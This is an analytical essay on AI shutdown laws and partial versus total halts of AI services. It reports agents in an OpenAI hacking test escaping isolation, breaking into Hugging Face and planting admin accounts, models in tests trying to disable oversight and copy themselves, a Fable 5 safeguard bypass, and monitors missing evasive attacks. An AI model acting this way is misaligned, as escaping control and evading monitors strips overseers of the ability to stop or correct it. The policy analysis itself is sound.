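California lawmakers took up AI shutdown again on 7 December 2026, when state senators introduced a package of bills. The package would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

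Congress could still limit state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill with sponsors from both parties, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let states keep stricter rules, though she has not published a new text. The barred subjects don't include preparing for shutdown, so a state duty to do so might survive with or without that change. If a state shutdown law also required incident reports, that requirement could be blocked.

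### Markets made up of AI agents

All these laws and bills assume that the danger lies in a particular model or product and that a company is responsible for it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper that Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues published in December 2025, instead considers the possibility that many agents with limited, complementary skills might together achieve what none of them could alone. The paper proposes that such agents deal with one another inside controlled markets, with safeguards that include tiered halts much like those on a stock exchange.

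A practical advantage of this kind of halt is that the marketplace's operator can pause transactions without controlling the models behind them. It could also cover agents that the AI Kill Switch Act would miss. If a thousand small models caused a disaster together, each might have cost far less than $100 million to develop.

The stock-market evidence applies more directly here than to a chatbot because the participants are trading. Software agents could also calculate faster than any human trader how close the market was to a published trigger, so the rush before a halt could be worse. A short first pause or periodic auctions could reduce that rush, as in other markets.

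### Whether a partial halt is enough

Supporters of graduated powers argue that officials will act sooner if they have a milder option than a total shutdown. A total shutdown can break thousands of products at once and, in some industries, lead to deaths, so an official with no other option may wait while the danger grows. Some of the bill's supporters also make a commercial argument. Mark Beall, who leads The AI Policy Network, compares the ability to shut down AI to the brakes that let a car go fast. He argues that customers will trust an AI agent with more important work if somebody can stop it.

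On the other hand, a partial halt may leave a dangerous system running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, sets out the technical means governments could use to coordinate a halt to dangerous AI development and deployment. A halt that broad makes most sense if nobody can tell how far the danger extends. A developer that misunderstands what went wrong may block cyberattacks but leave the model free to deceive its users. A model that resists control might also treat a mild restriction as a warning. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, notes in the press release that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown.

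Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Let *p* be the chance that serious harm continues after a partial halt, and *t* the chance that it continues after a total one. A total halt is worth its extra cost when

(*p* − *t*) × cost of the harm > cost of a total halt − cost of a partial halt

Suppose a total halt would cost customers $200 million and a partial one $20 million. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the total halt is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of harm by at least 18 percentage points more than the partial halt does. If the harm would cost $100 billion, 0.18 points more is enough. Someone who fears human extinction, as the campaign group ControlAI does, will therefore want a total halt at almost any sign that a partial one might fail.

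Supporters of graduated powers can reply that this depends on *t* as much as on *p*. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, or a model has already copied itself to other machines, shutting down one company's service may achieve little more than a partial halt. This is a strong argument against shutting down a single company, but it is also the best argument for the coordinated halt that Barnett and colleagues describe, because stopping every comparable system would lower *t*. Such a halt would cost far more and would need the cooperation of rival governments.

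The two positions can be combined. ControlAI supports the AI Kill Switch Act but insists that addressing the risk of extinction will take more work. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to try the mild measures first, so an official could order a total shutdown within minutes of finding that an incident had occurred. O'Brien and colleagues also end one of their hypothetical cases with a total shutdown, because a partial halt had failed and nobody yet knew why. The more serious objection for those who want total halts is that the bill doesn't cover models still inside the laboratory, where the July breach began.

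### Who should hold the switch

People who agree on what a switch should do may still disagree about who should use it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The June order is a good example of this. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government showed enormous power over advanced AI without any coherent legal standard for using it.

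There are good reasons to distrust officials with this power. A Secretary serves a president and might threaten a shutdown to punish a company that had angered the administration. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same Secretary would decide whether an incident had happened, choose the response and hear the first appeal. Non-public information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, which would protect trade secrets and details useful to attackers but make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. Officials also usually know less than the developer about how a model works and who depends on it.

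The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require every advanced model on sale in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed that a committee study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because of the delay it would cause.

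Paul's question is partly about scope, and a narrower definition could answer it. The more serious problem with Kennedy's approach is that the company is best placed to act in the first minutes but also most likely to wait too long.

Even if the law gave officials no power to order a shutdown, they could still force one. The government stopped Fable 5 with an export rule that nobody had designed for the purpose, and it could do so again. Rozenshtein's complaint therefore supports writing a standard as much as it supports withholding power. The AI Kill Switch Act would supply part of that standard by defining incidents, requiring proportionality and providing a route to court. But it wouldn't restrict the use of export controls, so a Secretary of Commerce who found the Act's conditions inconvenient could use those controls instead.

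A shutdown switch could also be dangerous, whoever holds it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal duty to maintain a switch would not help them much unless the switch worked from outside those servers. An attacker who gained control of a switch could cut off every hospital and power company that relied on the model. Requiring two people to approve a total shutdown would reduce that danger, but it would slow the response to a real emergency. A switch that could only trigger a partial halt would need less protection, because an attacker could do less damage with it.

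Lieu's office cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful models, but those voters may still disagree about who should order a shutdown. One workable division of authority would let the company impose any halt at once, let an official order one for a few days if the company refuses, and require a court's approval to extend the official's order. The official could then respond to an emergency but couldn't alone keep a model off indefinitely. The court would also have to decide what the company must show before it could resume service, which the bill leaves out.

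## What a partial halt requires technically

To halt part of its service, an AI developer needs to know who its users are, tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and have another model ready to take over. It also has to control every route to the model, interrupt long tasks safely, keep records that show whether the halt worked, and have staff practice carrying one out. Developers seem to have made the most progress in sorting requests and to have the furthest to go in stopping agents quickly.

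### Knowing who the user is

In June 2026 Anthropic could see its customers' accounts but not their nationalities. Identity checks take time, so a developer that wants to exempt some users from a halt has to vet them beforehand.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A developer that had already vetted users in this way could tighten the safeguards for everyone else in an emergency and let vetted laboratories keep working.

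The developer has to attach this information to the account, because the model can't check what a user tells it. In testing, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of the company's models.

Advance vetting also misses people whose need arises suddenly. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team wanted a model to help reconstruct the attack. According to MindStudio, an AI software company, commercial models refused because their safeguards treated the attack records like a request for attack code. The team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers instead. A company under attack can't wait days for approval, so it would help if developers vetted likely targets beforehand.

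### Sorting requests with a safety classifier

A safety classifier lets a developer halt one capability without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company revised one. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and allow, and asked experts to comment on them. The staff then produced training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.

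Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and blocking them also protects against some attacks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous ones score at least 80, and the developer blocks everything above 50. An attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 20 points. A request that would have scored 85 now scores 65, so the classifier still blocks it. A request that would have scored 65 now scores 45 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. However, the margin also prevents honest users from getting answers to requests that score between 50 and 80.

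Classifiers now raise fewer false alarms and need less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a classifier for dangerous chemistry on 5,000 conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added only 3.5 percent and refused 0.05 percent of requests during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It saves computing by using a light first check to decide which requests go to a more thorough classifier. Out of a million requests, the thorough classifier would check about 55,000 and refuse about 500. The two refusal figures measure slightly different things, but the drop in computing alone makes it much easier to keep a classifier running all the time.

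A developer that wants broader protection quickly can impose a crude capability halt at once, but may need weeks to make it precise. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. More than 95 percent of the model's early sessions involved no block, but biologists fared much worse. Two months later, a revised classifier cut biology blocks by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could then help people interpret laboratory results or study for a course, though it still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules.

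Some requests will stay ambiguous however good the classifier becomes. For example, a poisoner might ask how to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, but scientists did the same to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Catch rates are harder to measure than false-alarm rates because attackers change their methods. Testers of the 2026 classifier looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole field. No single method got answers to all eight of their dangerous questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. A single known method is easier to stop, as Anthropic's repair of the June bypass showed.

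Monitors that watch for misbehaviour by the model itself have done worse. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run past the monitor ten times. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of them in all ten. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour may be higher. Still, a system that is good at spotting dangerous questions may not reliably spot a dangerous agent.

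### Removing the capability by retraining

A developer can also try to retrain the model so that it no longer has the dangerous skill, which researchers call unlearning. If this worked completely, no clever wording could bring the skill back. But retraining takes longer than adding a filter, and it is hard to prove that a skill is gone rather than just difficult to reach. Retraining can also damage useful skills. For example, attacking a program and repairing it require much of the same knowledge.

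Retraining a model to remove a skill also removes it for every user. Anthropic can offer Fable and Mythos from the same weights because those weights retain the skill for vetted users. If Anthropic had removed the skill, it would have to run a second model for those users and restore the old weights to end the halt. A classifier is therefore better for an emergency halt. Retraining makes more sense as a permanent repair, when nobody should have the skill or when the developer plans to release the weights.

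### Having a weaker model ready

Users are told when Fable 5 sends a blocked request to its fallback model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, customers can choose a refusal instead. A refusal may suit a business whose software depends on one model's exact behaviour, because an obvious error is easier to handle than a worse result that is hard to notice.

A fallback model is useful only if it lacks the dangerous capability that caused the halt. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, the fallback model, and found that it could also identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had identified through the June bypass. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 therefore did little to withhold the information. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. If the work had been dangerous, the company would have needed to use a weaker fallback or refuse the requests.

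Under the "safe fallback" proposal, regulators would require AI providers to prepare and test replacements for important uses, much as hospitals must have backup power. In its main example, a company uses a model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider learns that copies of the model are working together on an attack. The provider sends the company's requests to the previous model, rewriting the prompts to suit it, and the company calls in human experts to help watch its network. Both return to the newer model once engineers have repaired it.

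The proposal is only a sketch, and it doesn't settle how much spare capacity a replacement model would need or whether an older model would be a suitable replacement. A service that can't stop for even a few seconds would need a second model already loaded on idle processors. Replacing 5 percent of a model's work takes little spare capacity, but replacing all of it could take as many machines as the original used. The older model may also have the same fault. If developers come to distrust several generations of models, the last one they trust may be too weak for the work customers rely on.

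### Reaching every route

Even a good classifier fails if some customers can reach the model without passing through it. Running the classifier on the same servers as the model is safest, because it then checks every request, whichever application sent it. A cloud company that runs its own copy of the service has to install the restriction too, and the contract should specify how quickly.

Restrictions take effect more slowly in phone apps than on a company's servers. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta switches off features of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger when its servers run short of capacity. Changes on the servers take effect in seconds. On phones, an emergency update takes a couple of minutes, a silent notification to every phone takes about half an hour, and routine updates happen every six hours. A developer that relied on routine updates to its phone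 app to enforce a halt could leave a dangerous feature running for up to six hours.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An agent may be halfway through a job when the halt comes. Suppose it has moved 6,000 of a company's 10,000 customer records to a new database. If the operator cuts it off at once, some customers may exist in both databases and others in neither. Letting it finish the current record but not start the next avoids this, and if the agent has kept a list of completed records, a person or a fallback model can carry on from there. But an agent doing something harmful shouldn't get time to finish, so the operator needs both an immediate stop and one that lets the agent complete its current step. Long tasks should proceed in steps small enough to finish or reverse.

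The operator also has to choose how much to stop. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft business, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's account. Halting a request prevents one action, such as a suspicious payment, while the conversation continues. Halting a session ends one run of a task. Halting an agent ends all of its sessions, which makes sense if its instructions are faulty or someone has hijacked it. Halting the account stops everything the company runs on it, which makes sense if someone has stolen the account or a group of agents is acting together.

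MuleSoft's product halts an agent by blocking the credentials it needs, such as passwords and access keys. The company says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of credentials the operator controls. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents used credentials that strangers had accidentally left exposed on the internet, and OpenAI couldn't revoke those itself.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the problem of speed

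The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. The company had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were meant to work alone and without open internet access, but they found ways to contact one another and get online. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events.

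| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and got online without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a network security alert | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
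| 8 July | Got online again | No halt |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No halt |
| 19–20 July | Set off another alert inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the break-in |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the remaining versions of the main model |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any time in the two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. Problems with judgement and communication delayed the halt. The people who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages, although colleagues had seen some of these messages in May. OpenAI also had a gap in monitoring after 8 July, because it hadn't applied its system for checking models' written reasoning to these tests.

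OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out a new rule for pausing activity. Automated monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

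The rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the test, and they had already confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule would have helped only if the monitor had rated the alert as serious enough.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Taking an hour for the alert and the decision would then have been fast enough. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. Agents can also act in much less than an hour, and one gave its peers a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically if staff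 don't answer an alert, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for anyone.

Automatic shutdown and the 30-minute rule both need a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raised ten serious alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, staff would spend five hours a day on them. At 100 alerts they would need 50 hours, and would probably start dismissing alerts without checking them properly. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 percent of the amount used by the activity being monitored.

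The break-in also shows why halting one session or agent may not be enough. The agents came from separate test runs but passed discoveries to one another, so the rest could have carried on without any one of them. OpenAI is now building tools to halt every run of a given test, every agent of a given type, or every job of a given kind. It also reopened in stages after pausing all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code and reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time, giving safety research priority access to the new, more secure systems.

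### Checking that the halt worked

A developer needs a complete list of running copies before it can confirm that they have all stopped. By 23 July, OpenAI had received reports that everything using the family of models behind the break-in had shut down. Six days later, it found another version still running with little traffic.

It also has to find what the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of an internal service. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Ending a run doesn't close such accounts, so the developer needs a record of every account, file and connection an agent has made, and the agent must not be able to change that record. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to investigate misuse. Thirty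 days would have covered the time from the June alert to the discovery on 19 July, but not the first signs in May.

Logs show only what someone thought to record, so a developer could also test the halt directly through every app, cloud platform and customer connection, sending a harmless request that the restriction should block. Any normal answer would reveal a route that was still open.

### Rehearsal, and what Meta learned from Defcon

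Meta's Defcon is the best-documented system for switching off features in order of importance. Engineers add a switch, called a knob, to the code for each feature that users can temporarily do without. One knob makes Facebook list comments by time, which saves the work of running a model to rank them.

Engineers rank features by experiment. They first exclude essential functions, such as sending a message. They then switch off each remaining feature for a small group of users and compare that group with everyone else to measure the computing saved and any change in behaviour. The best features to switch off save a lot of computing with little effect on users. The effect on users determines which of three levels a feature belongs to. Level 3 is meant to cut a product's demand by 5 percent on busy occasions such as New Year's Eve, Level 2 by 10 percent after the loss of a data centre region,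 and Level 1 by 20 percent in a rare global failure.

In one test, Meza and colleagues moved traffic away from two data centre regions and switched on Level 2. Demand fell by 3.2 percent for Facebook's feed, 6 percent for its search and 8 percent for a shared memory service. These reductions are below the general 10 percent target, though each product sets its own. At Level 1, one product's users spent 11 percent less time in the app and posted or reacted 5 percent less, a noticeable loss but far smaller than an outage would cause.

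On 27 October 2022, demand for Facebook surged unexpectedly at its busiest time of day. Staff switched on Level 3, the milder level, at about 6:35 am, and Level 2 forty minutes later when demand kept rising. By 8:00 the surge had passed and they restored every feature. Staff were able to try the milder level first, and they lost little when it proved insufficient.

Meta practises much more often than stock exchanges do. Each team tests its knobs on a small share of users at least once a quarter, and the company runs a brief quarterly test on all users of a service. Staff also rehearse emergencies. Frequent tests are necessary because the software keeps changing, so a knob that saved 5 percent in spring may save much less by autumn. Full-scale tests also reveal connections between products. For example, switching off features in one background service reduced the load on Facebook even after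 Facebook's own features were back on. The engineers built the control tool to depend on as few other systems as possible, so that it would work during a failure.

An AI developer could copy only part of Meta's approach. In an overload, Meta can start by turning off the features users will miss least, because any saved capacity helps, but an AI developer has to turn off a dangerous capability even if it is the most popular. Meta's features are also mostly separate pieces of software, while a model's skills share the same weights. But much of an AI service is ordinary software built around the model, such as web browsing, code execution and access to email. A developer could give each of these an off switch and test it many times on a few users before an emergency.

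### Announced and silent restrictions

A developer also has to decide whether to tell users about a restriction. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to hide one. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They applied to requests about building the most advanced AI models, including the design of specialised chips or the systems used for training. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic's methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it answered, and adding small sets of extra trained weights. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

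Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the safeguard, which the forum user frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. People can probe a visible safeguard by trying different wordings until one gets through, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard gives them no signal to learn from, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false alarms.

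*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected that users would unknowingly receive deliberately weakened answers. The company apologised within a day or so and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had changed the safeguard so that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It warned that the change might lead to more false alarms for users.

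The critics had the better argument, because a silent restriction makes mistakes hard to find. If the classifier wrongly flags a researcher, they get a poor answer, assume the model isn't good at the task, and never complain. With few complaints, the developer concludes that the false-alarm rate is low. The researcher also doesn't know to switch to another model or ask for an exemption. And once people know that hidden limits exist, they may suspect one behind any bad answer, even though 99.97 percent of traffic is unaffected.

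Keeping a partial halt secret for a few days is easier to justify when it targets one suspected attacker, because a notice would alert him that he was under suspicion. Even then, a plain refusal is safer than a deliberately flawed answer if somebody might act on the answer.

### When a partial halt is enough

The choice between a partial and a total halt depends heavily on the catch rate. Suppose an AI service is worth $10 million a day to its users, and $0.5 million of that comes from a capability that has turned out to be dangerous. A classifier prevents 95 percent of the harm and wrongly blocks 3 percent of everything else. To keep things simple, suppose also that honest users lose the risky capability entirely. The daily cost of the partial halt, in millions of dollars, is then

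0.5 + (3% × 9.5) = 0.785, plus 5 percent of the harm

A total halt costs $10 million a day and prevents all the harm. If *H* is the daily harm with no halt at all, a total halt is better when

10 < 0.785 + 0.05*H*, which means *H* > 184

The total halt is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about $184 million a day. This threshold depends heavily on the catch rate.

| Share of harm prevented | Partial halt beats no halt above | Total halt beats partial halt above |
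|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.6 million a day | $18 million a day |
| 80% | $1.0 million | $46 million |
| 90% | $0.9 million | $92 million |
| 95% | $0.8 million | $184 million |
| 99% | $0.8 million | $922 million |

False alarms matter much less to this choice. If the classifier wrongly blocked 9 percent of other requests instead of 3, the threshold for a total halt would drop only from $184 million to $173 million. A developer facing a serious danger can therefore reasonably start with a wide safety margin. But the extra false alarms would cost users $0.57 million more a day, or about $34 million over two months, so the developer should narrow the margin as soon as it safely can.

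A good fallback model makes a total halt easier to justify. If an older, safe model could provide 80 percent of the value of whatever was halted, the total halt would cost $2 million a day and the partial halt about $0.16 million. The total halt would then be the better choice once the harm exceeded $37 million a day.

The calculation uses the share of harm prevented, which can be much lower than the share of requests blocked. Suppose an attacker needs only one dangerous answer and the classifier has a 95 percent chance of blocking each attempt. If the attempts are independent, he has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The classifier then prevents only about 36 percent of the harm, and the threshold for a total halt drops to around $14 million a day. Suspending his account after three blocked attempts would cut his chance to 14 percent, as long as he couldn't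 open another.

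## AI services that were halted in part or in whole

In June 2026, the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, the first time it had done this to a commercial AI model. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 for selected organisations, then reopened Fable 5 to the public with tighter limits on cybersecurity work.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. In April 2026 the company therefore gave the first one only to a small group of American firms, which could use it to repair their own systems before attackers found the flaws. By early June about 200 firms had access, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public.

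Officials were already uneasy about the list of partners. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government had approved 111 additional organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the government had asked Anthropic some weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so.

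In the week of the release, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that the agency replied that it did seem possible to strip away Fable 5's safeguards.

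On Friday 12 June, at about 1 pm Washington time, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. They cited a threat to national security but gave no details. Anthropic kept the models up after this informal request and argued that the bypass was minor. The Commerce Department's legal order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm. Anthropic complied, and users lost access at about 10 pm.

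### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The telephone request had covered all users. The letter was narrower because the department was relying on export law, which controls what foreigners receive. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a separate licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to a "foreign person" anywhere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

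The narrower demand was much harder to carry out. Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, a definition discussed in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Even a passport check would have misclassified some users, because a Canadian with permanent residence could have kept using Fable 5 but a Canadian on a student visa could not.

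The order also covered the staff of business customers, whom Anthropic mostly couldn't identify. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists internal tools, autonomous agents and sales platforms among the possible ways for staff to reach the models. Some companies' software automatically switches to the newest model, so it might have been sending foreign employees' requests to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to.

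The penalties gave Anthropic a further reason to halt more of its service than it had to. It risked prosecution if it let one foreigner through, but blocking millions of Americans broke no rule and lost it only revenue and goodwill. A company in that position will widen a partial halt until it is certain of complying, even if that means shutting everyone out. A regulator that wants a narrow halt could tolerate honest mistakes in the first few days, or choose a boundary that the developer can already enforce.

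The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Engineers usually need to use a model to repair its safeguards, so an order meant to get a fault fixed should exempt the people fixing it.

### The dispute over the danger

The government had good reason to take a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities through Fable 5, and outsiders had found a way past some of them within three days. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were below Mythos's level.

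Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also mentions the possibility that China could copy the model through distillation, or training another system on large numbers of the model's answers.

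Much of the government's complaint was about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks also denied any link to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Another official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

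Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the bypass had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. By 12 June it had received only verbal evidence.

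Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while a government official says the company knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead anyway. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both sides' accounts are consistent with Anthropic offering to work on the bypass but declining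 to withdraw the model in the meantime.

Anthropic's best evidence came later, when it gave the one exploit from the Amazon report to eight other models. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence would therefore not have denied it any capability shown in the report. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, examined both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

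On this evidence, withdrawing both models for weeks was excessive. But officials didn't have it on 12 June, and a pause of a day or two to run those tests would have been much easier to defend. The tests covered only what the bypass had produced, and officials also feared what else it might produce.

A milder step could probably have provided that time. Anthropic could have spent a few days blocking all requests to look for flaws in code, as it already did with most biology questions, though this would have hindered some programmers' work. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Officials may say such things afterwards to justify themselves. Even so, a developer that can quickly offer a partial halt gives officials an alternative to a total one.

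### A return in stages

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. The Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on 26 June. Lutnick's second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list. It also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

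The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, while the public version stayed off. That makes sense for a halt by user group, because Anthropic already knew who its Mythos customers were. Exempting foreign employees also removed the condition that had made it impossible to apply the June order narrowly. Anthropic now had to check which organisation an account belonged to, but not the user's nationality.

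Foreign organisations had to wait for access, including many that Anthropic had made Mythos partners so that they could repair their own software. The halt was meant to keep the tool from Chinese intelligence, but it also took the tool away from people defending against the same attackers, which weakened allied countries' cyber defences.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to a Reuters story by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but nobody published a list of the changes that would lead him to do so.

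Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, nearly 19 days after it went offline, with the new classifier in place and Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms got it back soon afterwards. At first, subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 before paying extra. Such a cap also limits the surge of delayed work that tends to follow a halt, even if it was set for commercial reasons.

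Within days, some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic had warned about the coding restrictions. For these users, the halt had eased but not fully ended.

The restrictions also affected OpenAI, which the order did not name. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in late June only to a small group of approved partners, and opened them to the public in July. A developer that has just seen a rival lose two models overnight has a strong reason to agree. Anthropic later warned investors that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports.

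### What the public never learned

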